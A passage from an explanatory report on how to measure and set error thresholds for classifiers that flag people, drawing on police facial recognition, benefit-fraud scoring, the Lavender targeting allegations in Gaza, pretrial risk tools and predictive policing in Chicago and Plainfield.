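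The 100% false share at the stations is even weaker evidence, because it comes from one alert. A system whose alerts were right 95% of the time would get its first alert wrong one time in 20. But if the railway alerts were as reliable as the Met's, the first would be wrong only one time in 200, so precision at the stations is probably lower than the Met's. One alert is too few to estimate how much lower.

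A perfect record also leaves uncertainty about the long-run error rate. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate after 180,000 faces produced 61 alerts, all correct. Those figures mean that up to 5% of alerts could be false in the long run, and that the rate per face could be as high as 1 in 60,000. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that a Home Office trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead had no false alerts among roughly 7,500 faces. That was enough to show that the trial met its target of 0.1%, since 3/7,500 is 0.04%, but the trial was far too small to show a rate as low as the one the Met reports.

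The 3/n rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the people the system will screen. Station cameras presumably scan the same commuters many times, so 330,000 faces may come from far fewer people. Repeat scans of a commuter who doesn't resemble anyone on the watchlist add little new evidence.

Facial recognition accumulates test cases easily, because every passer-by who sets off no alert counts as one. To show a false positive rate below 1 in 100,000, a benefit agency would have to confirm the eligibility of about 300,000 claimants. Few agencies could afford that, so most should probably make a weaker claim about their error rate.

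### The laboratory test behind the match setting

The British Transport Police sets its threshold at 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Met did the same in every 2026 deployment. Parliament's science and technology office, POST, gives a threshold of 0.6 for the Met's 2024–25 figures, but *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) explains that 0.6 is the Met's minimum and 0.64 its usual setting. The test both forces cite shows that the difference matters.

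*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes that test, which the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, carried out for the Met and South Wales Police. In summer 2022, about 400 volunteers, mostly extras from acting agencies, mingled with the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times, and staff scanned a barcode on the volunteer's badge to log every pass. The laboratory later replayed the video against a watchlist of about 178,000 custody images. It added the volunteers' photographs to the list to count recognitions and left them out to count false alerts.

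| Threshold | Passes where the system recognised the volunteer | False alerts in 4,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 46 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 19 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 10 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 2 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 |

With looser face-detection settings and a threshold of 0.60, the system recognised 89% and gave 12 false alerts. Quoting that 89% for a force that uses a threshold of 0.64 would overstate the share its system recognises.

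By the 3/n rule, zero false alerts in 4,000 passes only limits the rate to about 1 in 1,300. The test watchlist was about ten times as long as the Met's, and Mansfield assumes that false alerts fall in proportion to the length of the list, which lowers the limit to about 1 in 13,000. But the rule treats passes as independent, and these came from only 400 people. Both false alerts at a threshold of 0.62 came from the same person, so the limit should be higher.

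The best evidence for the Met's low false alert rate is therefore its live record. Its 2026 log shows a total of 17 confirmed false alerts among about 4.6 million faces, or about 1 in 270,000. This rate is for one product at one setting. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) estimates a false alert rate of about 1 in 5,700 for another live system, tested with a watchlist of 18,000 images at a threshold that some police deployments have used.

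For missed matches, by contrast, the laboratory test is much better evidence than the live record. If the Met's cameras recognised 79% of the people on its watchlist, its 2,067 correct alerts in 2024–25 imply about 2,600 passes by such people and about 550 misses. The real number of misses may well be higher. The testers had asked volunteers not to look down at their phones, and at the 0.60 threshold the system recognised 91% of them in thinner crowds but 85% in denser ones. In Cardiff, extreme heat broke the cameras and the replacement recognised far fewer people. The testers fixed this by changing the software settings and running the video again, but at a live deployment the people missed would already have walked past.

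If the cameras in the railway pilot had the same 79% detection rate, and two people on the watchlist had walked past, the chance of missing both would have been only about 4%. So either hardly anyone on the list came through the stations, or the cameras worked much worse there than in the test. Testing the station cameras on volunteers with badges could show which explanation is right.

### The people nobody investigates

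Mansfield's team could count misses because they knew who the volunteers were. They discarded all the alerts from the ordinary crowd because they could not tell which were correct. In live use, the British Transport Police immediately deletes the images and biometric data of people who do not trigger an alert. It keeps the camera footage for 31 days, but footage alone does not show who was in it. This deletion protects innocent people's privacy but makes misses very hard to count.

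Most operators check selectively, investigating only the people they flagged. The benefit agency in the example flagged 65,000 of its 1,000,000 claimants, and 16,000 of those flagged were ineligible. The agency can learn its precision, 25%, by properly investigating every flag, but it cannot see the 4,000 ineligible claimants the classifier missed. Its records would look the same if the classifier had missed 40,000. The base rate would then be 5.6% instead of 2%, and sensitivity would be 29% instead of 80%, while the false positive rate would hardly change, from 5% to 5.2%.

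Selective checking therefore barely distorts the estimated false positive rate when the people sought are rare. But it makes any estimate of sensitivity or the base rate unreliable, and an agency needs both to judge whether the classifier finds enough of the people sought to justify the wrong flags. The problem gets worse if the agency trains the next version on its own investigations, because the new classifier will learn only about the kinds of people the old one flagged.

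The remedy is to investigate a random sample of unflagged people in the same way as flagged people. In the example, about 0.43% of unflagged claimants are ineligible. A random sample of 1,000 would include about four ineligible claimants, which would give a range for sensitivity of 63% to 94%. A sample of 10,000 would include about 43 and narrow the range to 75% to 85%. An agency can get a more precise estimate from the same number of investigations by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where it expects most misses, as long as it weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. For example, if it checks one in ten people in a group, it should count each ineligible person it finds there as ten.

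About 9,957 of the 10,000 people in the larger sample are eligible, and the agency investigates them with no reason to suspect them. It can reduce this burden by telling people that it chose them at random and by continuing their payments throughout. But if the check is much gentler than the one flagged people get, the agency will find fewer of the ineligible claimants in the sample and overestimate the classifier's sensitivity.

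When targets are very rare, measuring sensitivity by investigating random people takes too many investigations to justify. With 100 terrorists among 10,000,000 people, a security service would have to investigate about 100,000 random people to expect to find one. It could test the classifier on known past cases instead, but the designers usually learned from those same cases. The service should therefore admit that it does not know the classifier's sensitivity.

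### Mistakes in the record of who was guilty

Measuring an error rate means comparing the classifier's flags with a record of the truth, called the reference label. If the label is wrong, the error rate is wrong too, usually in the operator's favour.

Suppose the benefit agency writes to all 65,000 flagged claimants and records everyone who does not answer as a fraud. If 30% of the 49,000 eligible people do not reply, because they have moved, are ill or never open official letters, the agency adds 14,700 innocent people to its 16,000 real cases. It will report a precision of 47%, when the true figure is 25%. Some of those people will later appeal and win. Unless someone tells the team that measures accuracy, the original findings will still count as correct, and the next classifier will be trained on data that labels people who do not answer letters as fraudsters.

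Label errors distort the estimate even more in a random sample. If only 10% of eligible people in the sample of 10,000 fail to reply, the agency will wrongly record about 996 people as ineligible, in addition to the 43 who really are. It will then conclude that its classifier missed about 97,000 ineligible claimants, when the true number is 4,000. A random audit is worth doing only if investigators phone or visit the people who don't reply.

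Agencies should keep unresolved cases separate and calculate the error rate twice, counting these cases first as correct flags and then as wrong ones. This is possible with the Met's log, which has a column for "true" alerts that nobody confirmed, apparently because officers did not establish who the person was. In 2026, about 48 of 2,878 alerts were in this column. The share of alerts that were false was 0.6% if all of these were correct and 2.3% if none were. Fraud findings can take months to overturn, so agencies should also recalculate old error rates as appeals finish.

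The Met counts an alert as true if the camera matched the right face, whether or not the person had done anything to justify an arrest. Only 962 people were arrested after the 2,077 alerts of 2024–25, and BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes Big Brother Watch's objection that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. This is not necessarily a fault, since the watchlist includes people such as sex offenders whose court conditions officers want to check. But the 99.5% precision measures how often alerts correctly identified someone on the watchlist, so an alert for someone who should have been removed last month still counts as correct.

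Pollanen points out that many published evaluations of risk tools for defendants measure common outcomes, such as any new arrest, which makes the tools look more useful than they are for predicting rare violence.

### Why AUC is not an error rate

The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random guilty person above a random innocent one. It averages performance over every possible threshold, including thresholds that would flag half the population. An operator uses one threshold, normally a strict one, and two classifiers with the same AUC can have very different error rates at that threshold.

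Suppose classifier A gives half of the 20,000 ineligible claimants higher scores than any eligible claimant, and scores the other half no differently from eligible claimants. Its AUC is 0.75, because it ranks the first group above eligible claimants every time and the second group above them half the time. Classifier B spreads all the ineligible claimants evenly among the higher-scoring half of eligible claimants. On average, an ineligible claimant outranks three quarters of eligible ones, so its AUC is also 0.75.

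With a high enough threshold, A finds 10,000 ineligible claimants and flags nobody who is eligible. At a threshold that flags 0.1% of eligible people, B flags 980 of them and only 40 ineligible claimants, a precision of 4%. Lowering the threshold doesn't improve B's precision, because its likelihood ratio never rises above 2.

Real classifiers fall somewhere between the two, and the AUC does not show where. It also stays the same when an operator changes the threshold, although in Mansfield's test raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.64 cut false alerts from 46 to none. Anyone judging a running system should ask how many people it flagged at the threshold in use, how many of those flags were wrong, and what a random check of the people it did not flag found.

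## Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold spares more innocent people but misses more guilty ones. Any threshold implies a view about how many missed cases are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful action. A simple rule from decision theory makes that view explicit.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a person is guilty, given their score. Let C_FP be the harm of acting on an innocent person (a false positive) and C_FN the harm of leaving a guilty one alone (a false negative). If the operator acts, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the person is innocent with probability 1 − p. If the operator does nothing, the expected harm is p × C_FN. Acting does no more harm than waiting when

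(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so the agency does not have to value either of them in pounds. If a wrongful suspension of benefit is four times as bad as a missed overpayment, the agency should suspend only when the probability of an overpayment is at least 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read as a ratio of harms, that gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91. Benjamin Franklin preferred a hundred to one, which gives about 0.99.

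The rule works only if p is a real probability, and a score of 80 out of 100 may not mean an 80% chance of guilt. Recalibration shows which score corresponds to a probability of 0.8. C_FN should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If suspending a payment prevents only half the loss from an overpayment, C_FN halves and the agency's threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.89.

By the same rule, an operator who acts at probability p is treating a wrongful action as at most p/(1 − p) times as bad as a missed case.

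| Lowest probability at which the operator acts | Most that a wrongful action can count for, if a missed case counts as 1 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 91% | 10 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

An agency that suspends payments at p = 0.2 is treating a wrongful suspension as no more than a quarter as bad as a missed overpayment. Its officials may never have considered this weighting, and many would reject it if asked. If they do reject it, they should raise the threshold.

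### The person who only just qualifies

The cost rule applies to each person separately, so flagging is hardest to justify for someone whose score barely reaches the threshold. Suppose the 65,000 people the benefit classifier flagged fall into three score bands. The numbers for each band are invented, but they add up to the earlier totals.

| Score band | People flagged | Ineligible | Eligible | Share ineligible |
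|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Middle | 15,000 | 4,500 | 10,500 | 30% |
| Low | 40,000 | 2,500 | 37,500 | 6% |
| All | 65,000 | 16,000 | 49,000 | 25% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the agency should suspend payments only in the high band, because seven out of ten people in the middle band are eligible. If it also suspended payments in the middle band, an official could still truthfully say that most suspensions were right, since overall precision would be 54%.

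The agency could meet even a strict precision target while suspending people who are probably eligible. If it suspended the whole high band and 2,000 people from the middle one, its precision would be exactly 80%, although 1,400 of those 2,000 people are eligible. To check whether it is following the cost rule, the agency should investigate a sample of people just above the threshold. If about 80% of them are ineligible, a sample of about 400 would measure that share to within four percentage points.

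The threshold for sending letters is much lower. If a letter to an eligible claimant does one-fiftieth as much harm as a missed overpayment, the threshold is about 2%, and the agency can write to claimants in all three bands.

Some people land just above a threshold only because their data are noisy. Blood services face this problem when they screen donors for low haemoglobin. Finger-prick readings vary a lot, so many services repeat a low reading but accept a high one straight away. *When to Repeat a Biomarker Test?* (Manathunga, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) shows how such rules change the balance between turning away healthy donors and taking blood from anaemic ones.

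The donor-screening simulations use a haemoglobin cut-off of 14.4 grams per decilitre and a measurement error of 0.6. If errors are independent and normally distributed, a donor whose true level is 14.7 fails a single reading 31% of the time but fails both of two readings only 10% of the time. A donor at 14.1, who should not give blood, passes a single reading 31% of the time but passes at least one of two readings 52% of the time. Similarly, an agency that rescored only the people it had flagged would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more guilty ones. Rescoring would help much less if it used the same faulty records.

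### Staff, savings and fixed rates

A common way to set a threshold without weighing the consequences of errors is to flag as many people as the staff can handle. An agency that can investigate 10,000 claimants takes the 10,000 highest scores. This is a sensible way to ration investigators' time, since each hour goes to the most suspicious case left. But the evidence needed for a flag then depends on the size of the workforce. If the agency hires enough people to handle 25,000 cases, it will start flagging claimants who have a 30% chance of being ineligible, although nothing about those claimants has changed. If fraud then falls by half, the agency will still flag 25,000. Limited capacity gives innocent people some protection, but only until a computer can suspend payments without staff.

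A savings target does more to encourage wrong flags. If stopping each ineligible claimant saves £2,000, the high band meets a target of £18 million. To meet a target of £27 million, the agency has to add the middle band, suspending 10,500 more eligible people to catch 4,500 more ineligible ones. Wrongful suspensions do not count against the target, and may count towards it until somebody appeals. A target for the average return, such as the 3:1 that the UK government expects from fraud work, can hide poor returns near the threshold, just as average precision hides weak flags there.

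A fixed false positive rate limits the risk to each innocent person, but it does not adjust for the base rate. If the share of ineligible claimants fell from 2% to 0.2%, the chance that someone in the middle band was ineligible would fall from 30% to 4%. An operator who kept the old threshold would be accepting far weaker evidence without having decided to.

Finally, people in charge may demand more results, and a threshold can then fall from one day to the next. The most serious account of this comes from a war.

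### Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) investigates a scoring system that six Israeli intelligence officers said the army used in Gaza. According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The commander of the intelligence unit 8200 wrote in a book that such a system can use clues like sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

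About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The officers said the army then allowed them to treat Lavender's selections almost as orders, and one said that "mistakes were treated statistically." Before a strike on an alleged junior militant, they checked only that the target was a man, which took about 20 seconds.

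A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. described constant pressure to find more targets. On days with too few targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold." The system marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the number depended on the threshold, and lower thresholds brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

If 90% of those 37,000 people were militants, the army had wrongly marked about 3,700. That is only about 0.16% of everyone else in Gaza, so an official could have described the same system as more than 99.8% accurate for civilians. The sample of 300 cases was large enough for its purpose, since chance alone would move the result only between about 87% and 93%. But it measured precision at only one threshold, and lowering the threshold adds people who are less likely to be militants. Suppose the army had marked 20,000 people at 90% precision and then added 17,000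 at 50%. It would have wrongly marked 10,500 people while its staff still quoted a 10% error rate.

The 90% figure also depends on what counts as a militant. One source who had worked with the data team said that the training data included civil defence workers, and that this made Lavender more likely to select civilians.

Under the cost rule, striking at 90% treats the death of a wrongly marked man as at most nine times as bad as leaving a junior militant alive. That comparison leaves out most of the harm because it doesn't count bystanders. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. At a limit of 15, ten strikes could kill one wrongly marked man and 150 bystanders. Even a perfect classifier would have done little to protect the bystanders.

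The Israeli army rejects this account. It told +972 Magazine that its AI systems only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. It denied having a kill list. A report in the AI Incident Database says the army had earlier acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

Evidence from outside the six interviews supports some of the account. In a 2023 lecture, which Israeli media covered at the time, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the commander said, while stressing that humans made the final decisions. So the army evidently had a scoring system with an adjustable threshold. B. is the only source for the claim that officers lowered it on slow days.

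There is also evidence of pressure from the top. In an opinion piece for +972 Magazine, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites a Yedioth Ahronoth report about a cabinet meeting some 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" The army did not have 5,000 approved targets at the time, but by 10 November 2023 it said it had attacked 15,000. This makes B.'s description of the pressure more believable, but it is not evidence of what anyone did to Lavender's threshold.

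In September 2026 the journalist behind the original investigation and a co-director released a documentary, *NAZA*. It uses interviews with 24 soldiers (Abraham and Szor, 2026, *‘NAZA’*), but the two had already published some of the testimony as articles, so the film is only partly new evidence. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the army again denied letting AI select targets. The army also said it could not verify the service or role of an interviewee who described a strike risking 500 civilian deaths (Ynet, 2026, *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths*).

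*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis which found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that other intelligence should confirm a model's identifications unless they are almost certain, and preferably even then. None of this establishes how often the army moved the threshold. The army does not appear to have released the accuracy sample or a record of the settings, either of which would help to test B.'s claim.

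### Standards of proof

Courts have long used thresholds. In American law, most civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Some more serious decisions require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Pollanen puts these at above 50%, 75% and 95%, and cites a 1982 survey in which federal judges' answers averaged about 55% for a preponderance and 75% for clear and convincing evidence.

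Under the cost rule, acting at 75% probability is justified if a wrongful decision is up to three times as bad as a missed one, and acting at 95% is justified if it is up to 19 times as bad. Pollanen's figure for criminal conviction is therefore stricter than Blackstone's ratio. At a base rate of 3%, the high-risk labels that courts use before trial are right about one time in nine, which is far below all of these standards. A judge who detained everyone with the label would, on average, be treating jailing a harmless person as about an eighth as bad as failing to prevent a violent crime.

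Pollanen recommends that courts not use these labels to support high-confidence detention decisions when precision is below 20%. That would rule out the current tools at typical base rates, but 20% would be a poor target because it still implies that a wrongful detention is only a quarter as bad as a missed violent crime.

Comparing a risk score with a standard of proof can also mislead. US federal law requires clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably keep the community safe. A judge could have very strong evidence that a defendant has a 10% chance of committing a violent crime, but the standard of proof would not settle whether 10% is dangerous enough. The Appeal's *Virtually No One Is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* therefore argues that laws should specify the probability, the type of harm and the time period.

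### What risk justifies detention

Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, tried to estimate the harms of detention and crime directly. They asked people to imagine being both a prisoner and a crime victim, with questions such as how much time in jail would be as bad as a burglary. The median answer was one day for a burglary, three days for a robbery, and a month for an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

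Stevenson and Mayson count the harm to every detainee in full, including those who would have committed a crime. Their reason is that the law forbids punishment before trial, so the state may not treat a defendant's suffering as deserved. This changes the cost rule, which so far has treated action against a guilty person as harmless. Let D be the harm of detention and H the harm of the crime. Detaining an innocent person costs D, but failing to detain a guilty one costs only H − D, because detention would have harmed that person too. Putting these into the rule gives

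p ≥ D / (D + H − D) = D/H.

D equals H for a month in jail and an aggravated assault, so a judge would have to be certain that the assault would happen to justify detention. If the crime were twice as bad as the detention, the required probability would be 50%. Pollanen reads Stevenson and Mayson as requiring a probability well above 50%, but that is right only for crimes less than twice as bad as the time in jail.

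Real predictions fall far short of this. In one validation study of COMPAS, people in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one offence. On these values, the offence would need to be 40 times as bad as an aggravated assault to justify jailing them. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people who warrant detention.

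The exact numbers should be treated with some caution, because respondents were answering hypothetical questions and some thought jail much less harmful than the median answer implies. The survey also leaves out fear in the community and the cost of running jails, though Stevenson and Mayson expect both crime and jail to have such indirect effects. But even if jail were only a tenth as bad as respondents thought, a month of it would be justified only by a 10% chance of an aggravated assault, four times the risk in that top group.

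### Adding up harms to different people

The cost rule assumes that a large harm to one person can be weighed against smaller harms to others. Many philosophers reject this. If the government misses a £2,000 overpayment, each of 30 million taxpayers loses less than a hundredth of a penny, while a family whose payments stop by mistake may lose its home. Under the cost rule, enough missed overpayments will outweigh that family's loss, even though no taxpayer has a complaint nearly as serious as the family's.

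Stevenson and Mayson avoid part of this problem by asking each respondent to compare two harms that they might suffer themselves. They borrow John Rawls's idea that fair principles are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. But accepting a risk for yourself is different from imposing it on a stranger, and some people who are likely to be flagged have little to gain from the scheme.

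A better answer is to add a cap on individual risk that the agency must meet as well as the cost rule, however large the savings. In the benefit example, suspending the high band exposes each eligible claimant to an average risk of wrongful suspension of about 1 in 980. A cap of 1 in 500 a year would allow the agency to do this once a year, but not every three months if the errors fell on different people each time, because the yearly risk would then be about 1 in 245.

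A cap does not reduce the harm each unlucky claimant suffers. It must also limit the risk to particular people, not just the average, because their risk could be high even when the average is low.

### The gatecrashers

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published a puzzle in 1977 that remains however we weigh false positives against false negatives. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 of them paid, and nobody knows which. Any given spectator is more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, with a probability of 50.1%. So the organisers could apparently sue every spectator and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid.

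Most people think the organisers should not win even one case. A stricter threshold does not entirely fix the problem. If only 50 people had paid, the probability would be 95%, but there would still be no evidence about what any particular spectator did. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a court needs evidence causally connected to the act itself, which a count of ticket sales is not. Also, if a court will find against you whether or not you pay, you have no reason to buy a ticket.

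Defenders of statistical evidence can reply that refusing to use it lets all 501 gatecrashers off, and that courts accept DNA matches, which are also probabilistic. But DNA is usually at a crime scene because of something a particular person did. Among the inputs to a classifier, a record of a claimant's own flights is similarly evidence about what that claimant did, even if the record is sometimes wrong. A score based on the claimant's age or neighbourhood is much more like the ticket count. Predictions of future crime are even harder to defend on Thomson's view, because the evidence can't be connected to an act that hasn't happened yet.

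Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge that many thoughtful people think the state may never lock up a responsible adult only to prevent a future crime. They correctly point out that democracies do so routinely, for example in immigration detention, but this does not answer the moral objection.

Operators can often avoid the puzzle by getting better evidence. The cost rule compares acting with doing nothing, but the operator can usually check first. Suppose a claimant has a 90% chance of being ineligible, and count a missed overpayment as a harm of 1 and a wrongful suspension as a harm of 4. Suspending the payment has an expected harm of 0.4, and ignoring the flag has an expected harm of 0.9. If a phone call would settle the matter and counts as a harm of 0.05, the agency should make the call, even though the claimant is well above the threshold of 0.8. An operator who could easily have found out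 more is therefore not justified in acting on a high probability alone.

### Who estimates the harms

The officials who estimate C_FP will probably never have their own benefits stopped or spend a month in jail because of a flag. They are more likely to get the blame for a fraud or a murder they failed to prevent. On any given day, almost 500,000 people are in US jails awaiting trial. Stevenson and Mayson think the most likely explanation is a similar imbalance, in which the system gives less weight to the welfare of detainees than to that of potential victims.

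An agency can reduce this problem by asking people who have suffered wrongful flags how bad they were. It should then work with a range of answers instead of a single guess. If the answers from claimants, officials and taxpayers make a wrongful suspension anywhere from 2 to 20 times as bad as a missed overpayment, the threshold runs from 0.67 to 0.95. The middle band, at 30%, falls below that whole range, and suspending claimants in it would be wrong even if a wrongful suspension were only half as bad as a missed overpayment. The disagreement affects only the high band, at 90%, where suspension is justified on average if a wrongful suspension is no more than nine times as bad as a missed overpayment. An agency that cannot settle that question should check those claimants before stopping their money.

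## Checking which groups bear the errors

An average error rate can be acceptable while the rate for one group is not. In the benefit example, the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the 980,000 eligible claimants, or 49,000 people. Suppose that 98,000 of the eligible claimants were born abroad, and that the classifier wrongly flags 23% of them but only 3% of everyone else. It would then wrongly flag 22,540 people born abroad and 26,460 others, for the same total of 49,000. The agency could truthfully publish an error rate of 5% even though eligible claimants born abroad were almost eight times as likely as other eligible claimants to be wrongly flagged.

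An average error rate can hide differences between groups. Pollanen calculated that the COMPAS risk tool had a 9.2% false positive rate for violence, but the rate was 4.9% for white defendants and 14.2% for Black defendants.

Much of the evidence on unequal errors comes from predictive policing. Person-based systems score individuals by how likely they are to be involved in crime, while place-based systems predict where and when crimes will happen so that police can patrol there. A wrong prediction about a place affects everyone who lives there or passes through.

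### Chicago's list of people

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a Strategic Subject List of 426 people thought to be at high risk of gun violence, as victims or attackers. The model counted how often police had arrested a person alongside someone who was later murdered or one of that victim's associates.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated this pilot for RAND, a research institute. The police would not choose people for the list at random, so the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 unlisted people with similar links to murder victims. They gave most weight to those who best matched the listed people on age, race, arrest history and risk score. Over the following year, listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group. Listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be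 arrested for a shooting, though only nine of them were. One explanation the police offered was that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting.

Three of the 426 people on the list were murdered that year, out of 405 murder victims in the city, which is about 50 times the average resident's risk. Saunders and colleagues say 233 times, but they compare listed people with residents who had no criminal record. Even so, more than 99% of the people on the list were not murdered, and it included fewer than 1% of the city's murder victims. The evaluation did not test the model's accuracy in general. The developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people on an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months.

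About 77% of the people on the first list were African American. Fortune (2016) reports that the police stressed the program did not use race as an input. But later versions scored everyone police had arrested in the previous four years, so the people scored had the same racial makeup as the people arrested. By July 2018 the department had scored 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The program could score someone arrested for a non-violent misdemeanour but not a gunshot victim with no arrests.

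Arrests that never led to a conviction also affected the scores, and people whom police had warned because of their scores could face harsher charges if arrested again. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One district commander thought about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but only 16% were confirmed members according to the department's own data. Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5 of the model, and the department ended the program in November 2019.

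Neither review calculated error rates by race, so although many Black residents were on the first list, it is unclear whether the model was wrong about them more often than about other people.

Police can make better use of a list of people at risk than Chicago did. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* contrasts Chicago's list with focused deterrence, in which police warn the people at highest risk and also offer them social services. A review of two dozen evaluations found that most of these programs clearly reduced violence. In Chicago, commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and most just told officers to contact the people listed.

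### Plainfield's list of places

Geolitica, called PredPol until 2021, sold software that used past crime reports to predict crimes. Such software is hard to test because a patrol may prevent the crime that the software predicted. The news organisation The Markup asked 38 police departments for records of where officers had gone, and only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough. Plainfield's police said they had never used the predictions to direct patrols, so the software could be tested there with little risk of this problem.

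The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes the method. Each prediction was for a type of crime in a box about 500 feet across during a shift of about 11 hours. The journalists took all 23,760 predictions from 25 February to 18 December 2018 and removed the 129 whose boxes officers had visited. To be generous, they enlarged the boxes to 600 feet and counted a prediction as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in that box during that shift.

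| Type of crime | Predictions tested | Share correct | Crimes reported | Crimes the software predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 |
| Burglary | about 10,100 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | under 0.5% | 336 | 34 |

The Markup's conclusion that the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map seems too harsh for robberies and assaults. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so a 600-foot box placed at random would have been right roughly 0.05% of the time, a twelfth of the software's rate. For burglaries, the software was only about twice as good as chance. A fairer comparison is with officers who already know where robberies tend to happen, since police do not patrol at random either. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which also bought the software, wrote that many officers there believed they could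 make similar predictions themselves.

The best evidence in favour of place-based prediction is *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, which tested a forecasting model against a dedicated crime analyst. The model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analyst. Patrols that followed the model reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while those that followed the analyst had no significant effect. Saunders and colleagues point out that developers of predictive policing software co-wrote the study. Still, the study was a randomised experiment with real patrols, and Plainfield's experience does not refute it.

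Neither test shows which groups are affected by patrols in the wrong places. The Markup's earlier study of the 38 jurisdictions found that the software sent officers disproportionately to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. Such patrols can do harm even if officers find nothing. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites a study in which Black and Latino boys whom police had stopped showed more emotional distress afterwards, and then more delinquent behaviour.

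Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software, though it said it had not bought the prediction code. Predictive policing has therefore partly moved into broader products, even as the EU has banned some predictions of whether individuals will commit crimes.

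### Records of where police look

Police data record crimes that someone reported or an officer noticed. In the United States, a 2019 government report found that only 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police. For offences with no victim to report them, such as drug possession, the records depend even more on where officers go. A model trained on arrests therefore learns patterns of policing as well as patterns of crime.

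If police then follow the model's predictions, they can produce evidence that seems to confirm those predictions. Pollanen cites Lum and Isaac (2016), who showed that predictive policing trained on arrest data reproduces existing over-policing, and Ensign and colleagues (2018), who worked out conditions under which the disparities grow.

In an invented example, two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in one and 40 in the other because they used to patrol the first one more. They now have 100 patrols to assign, and each patrol will discover one crime wherever it goes. If the software sends every patrol to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime, the records become 160 and 40, and the first neighbourhood's share rises from 60% to 80%. If the software divides the patrols in proportion to the records, the totals become 120 and 80. The first neighbourhood's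 share stays at 60%, so the prediction looks accurate and the original error persists.

Dividing crimes by patrols would reveal the mistake, since each neighbourhood yields one crime per patrol. Reports from the public also weaken the loop, because people can report crimes where no officer is present. But this works only if the records show how police learned of each crime, and Plainfield's did not.

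False positives can enter police records too. In the Dutch police project Sensing, which looked for travelling criminal gangs, officers investigated cars that the system had flagged. Vice cites Amnesty International's finding that police databases recorded these investigations as relating to "mobile banditry" even when the flag was wrong.

### The surveillance ceiling

Heavier policing can also make a classifier less precise for heavily policed groups, even if they offend no more than anyone else. Pollanen calls this the surveillance ceiling. The argument concerns points-based tools, which flag anyone with enough risk markers, such as past arrests. Where police are more active, people who will never be violent pick up more markers, so the tools wrongly flag more of them.

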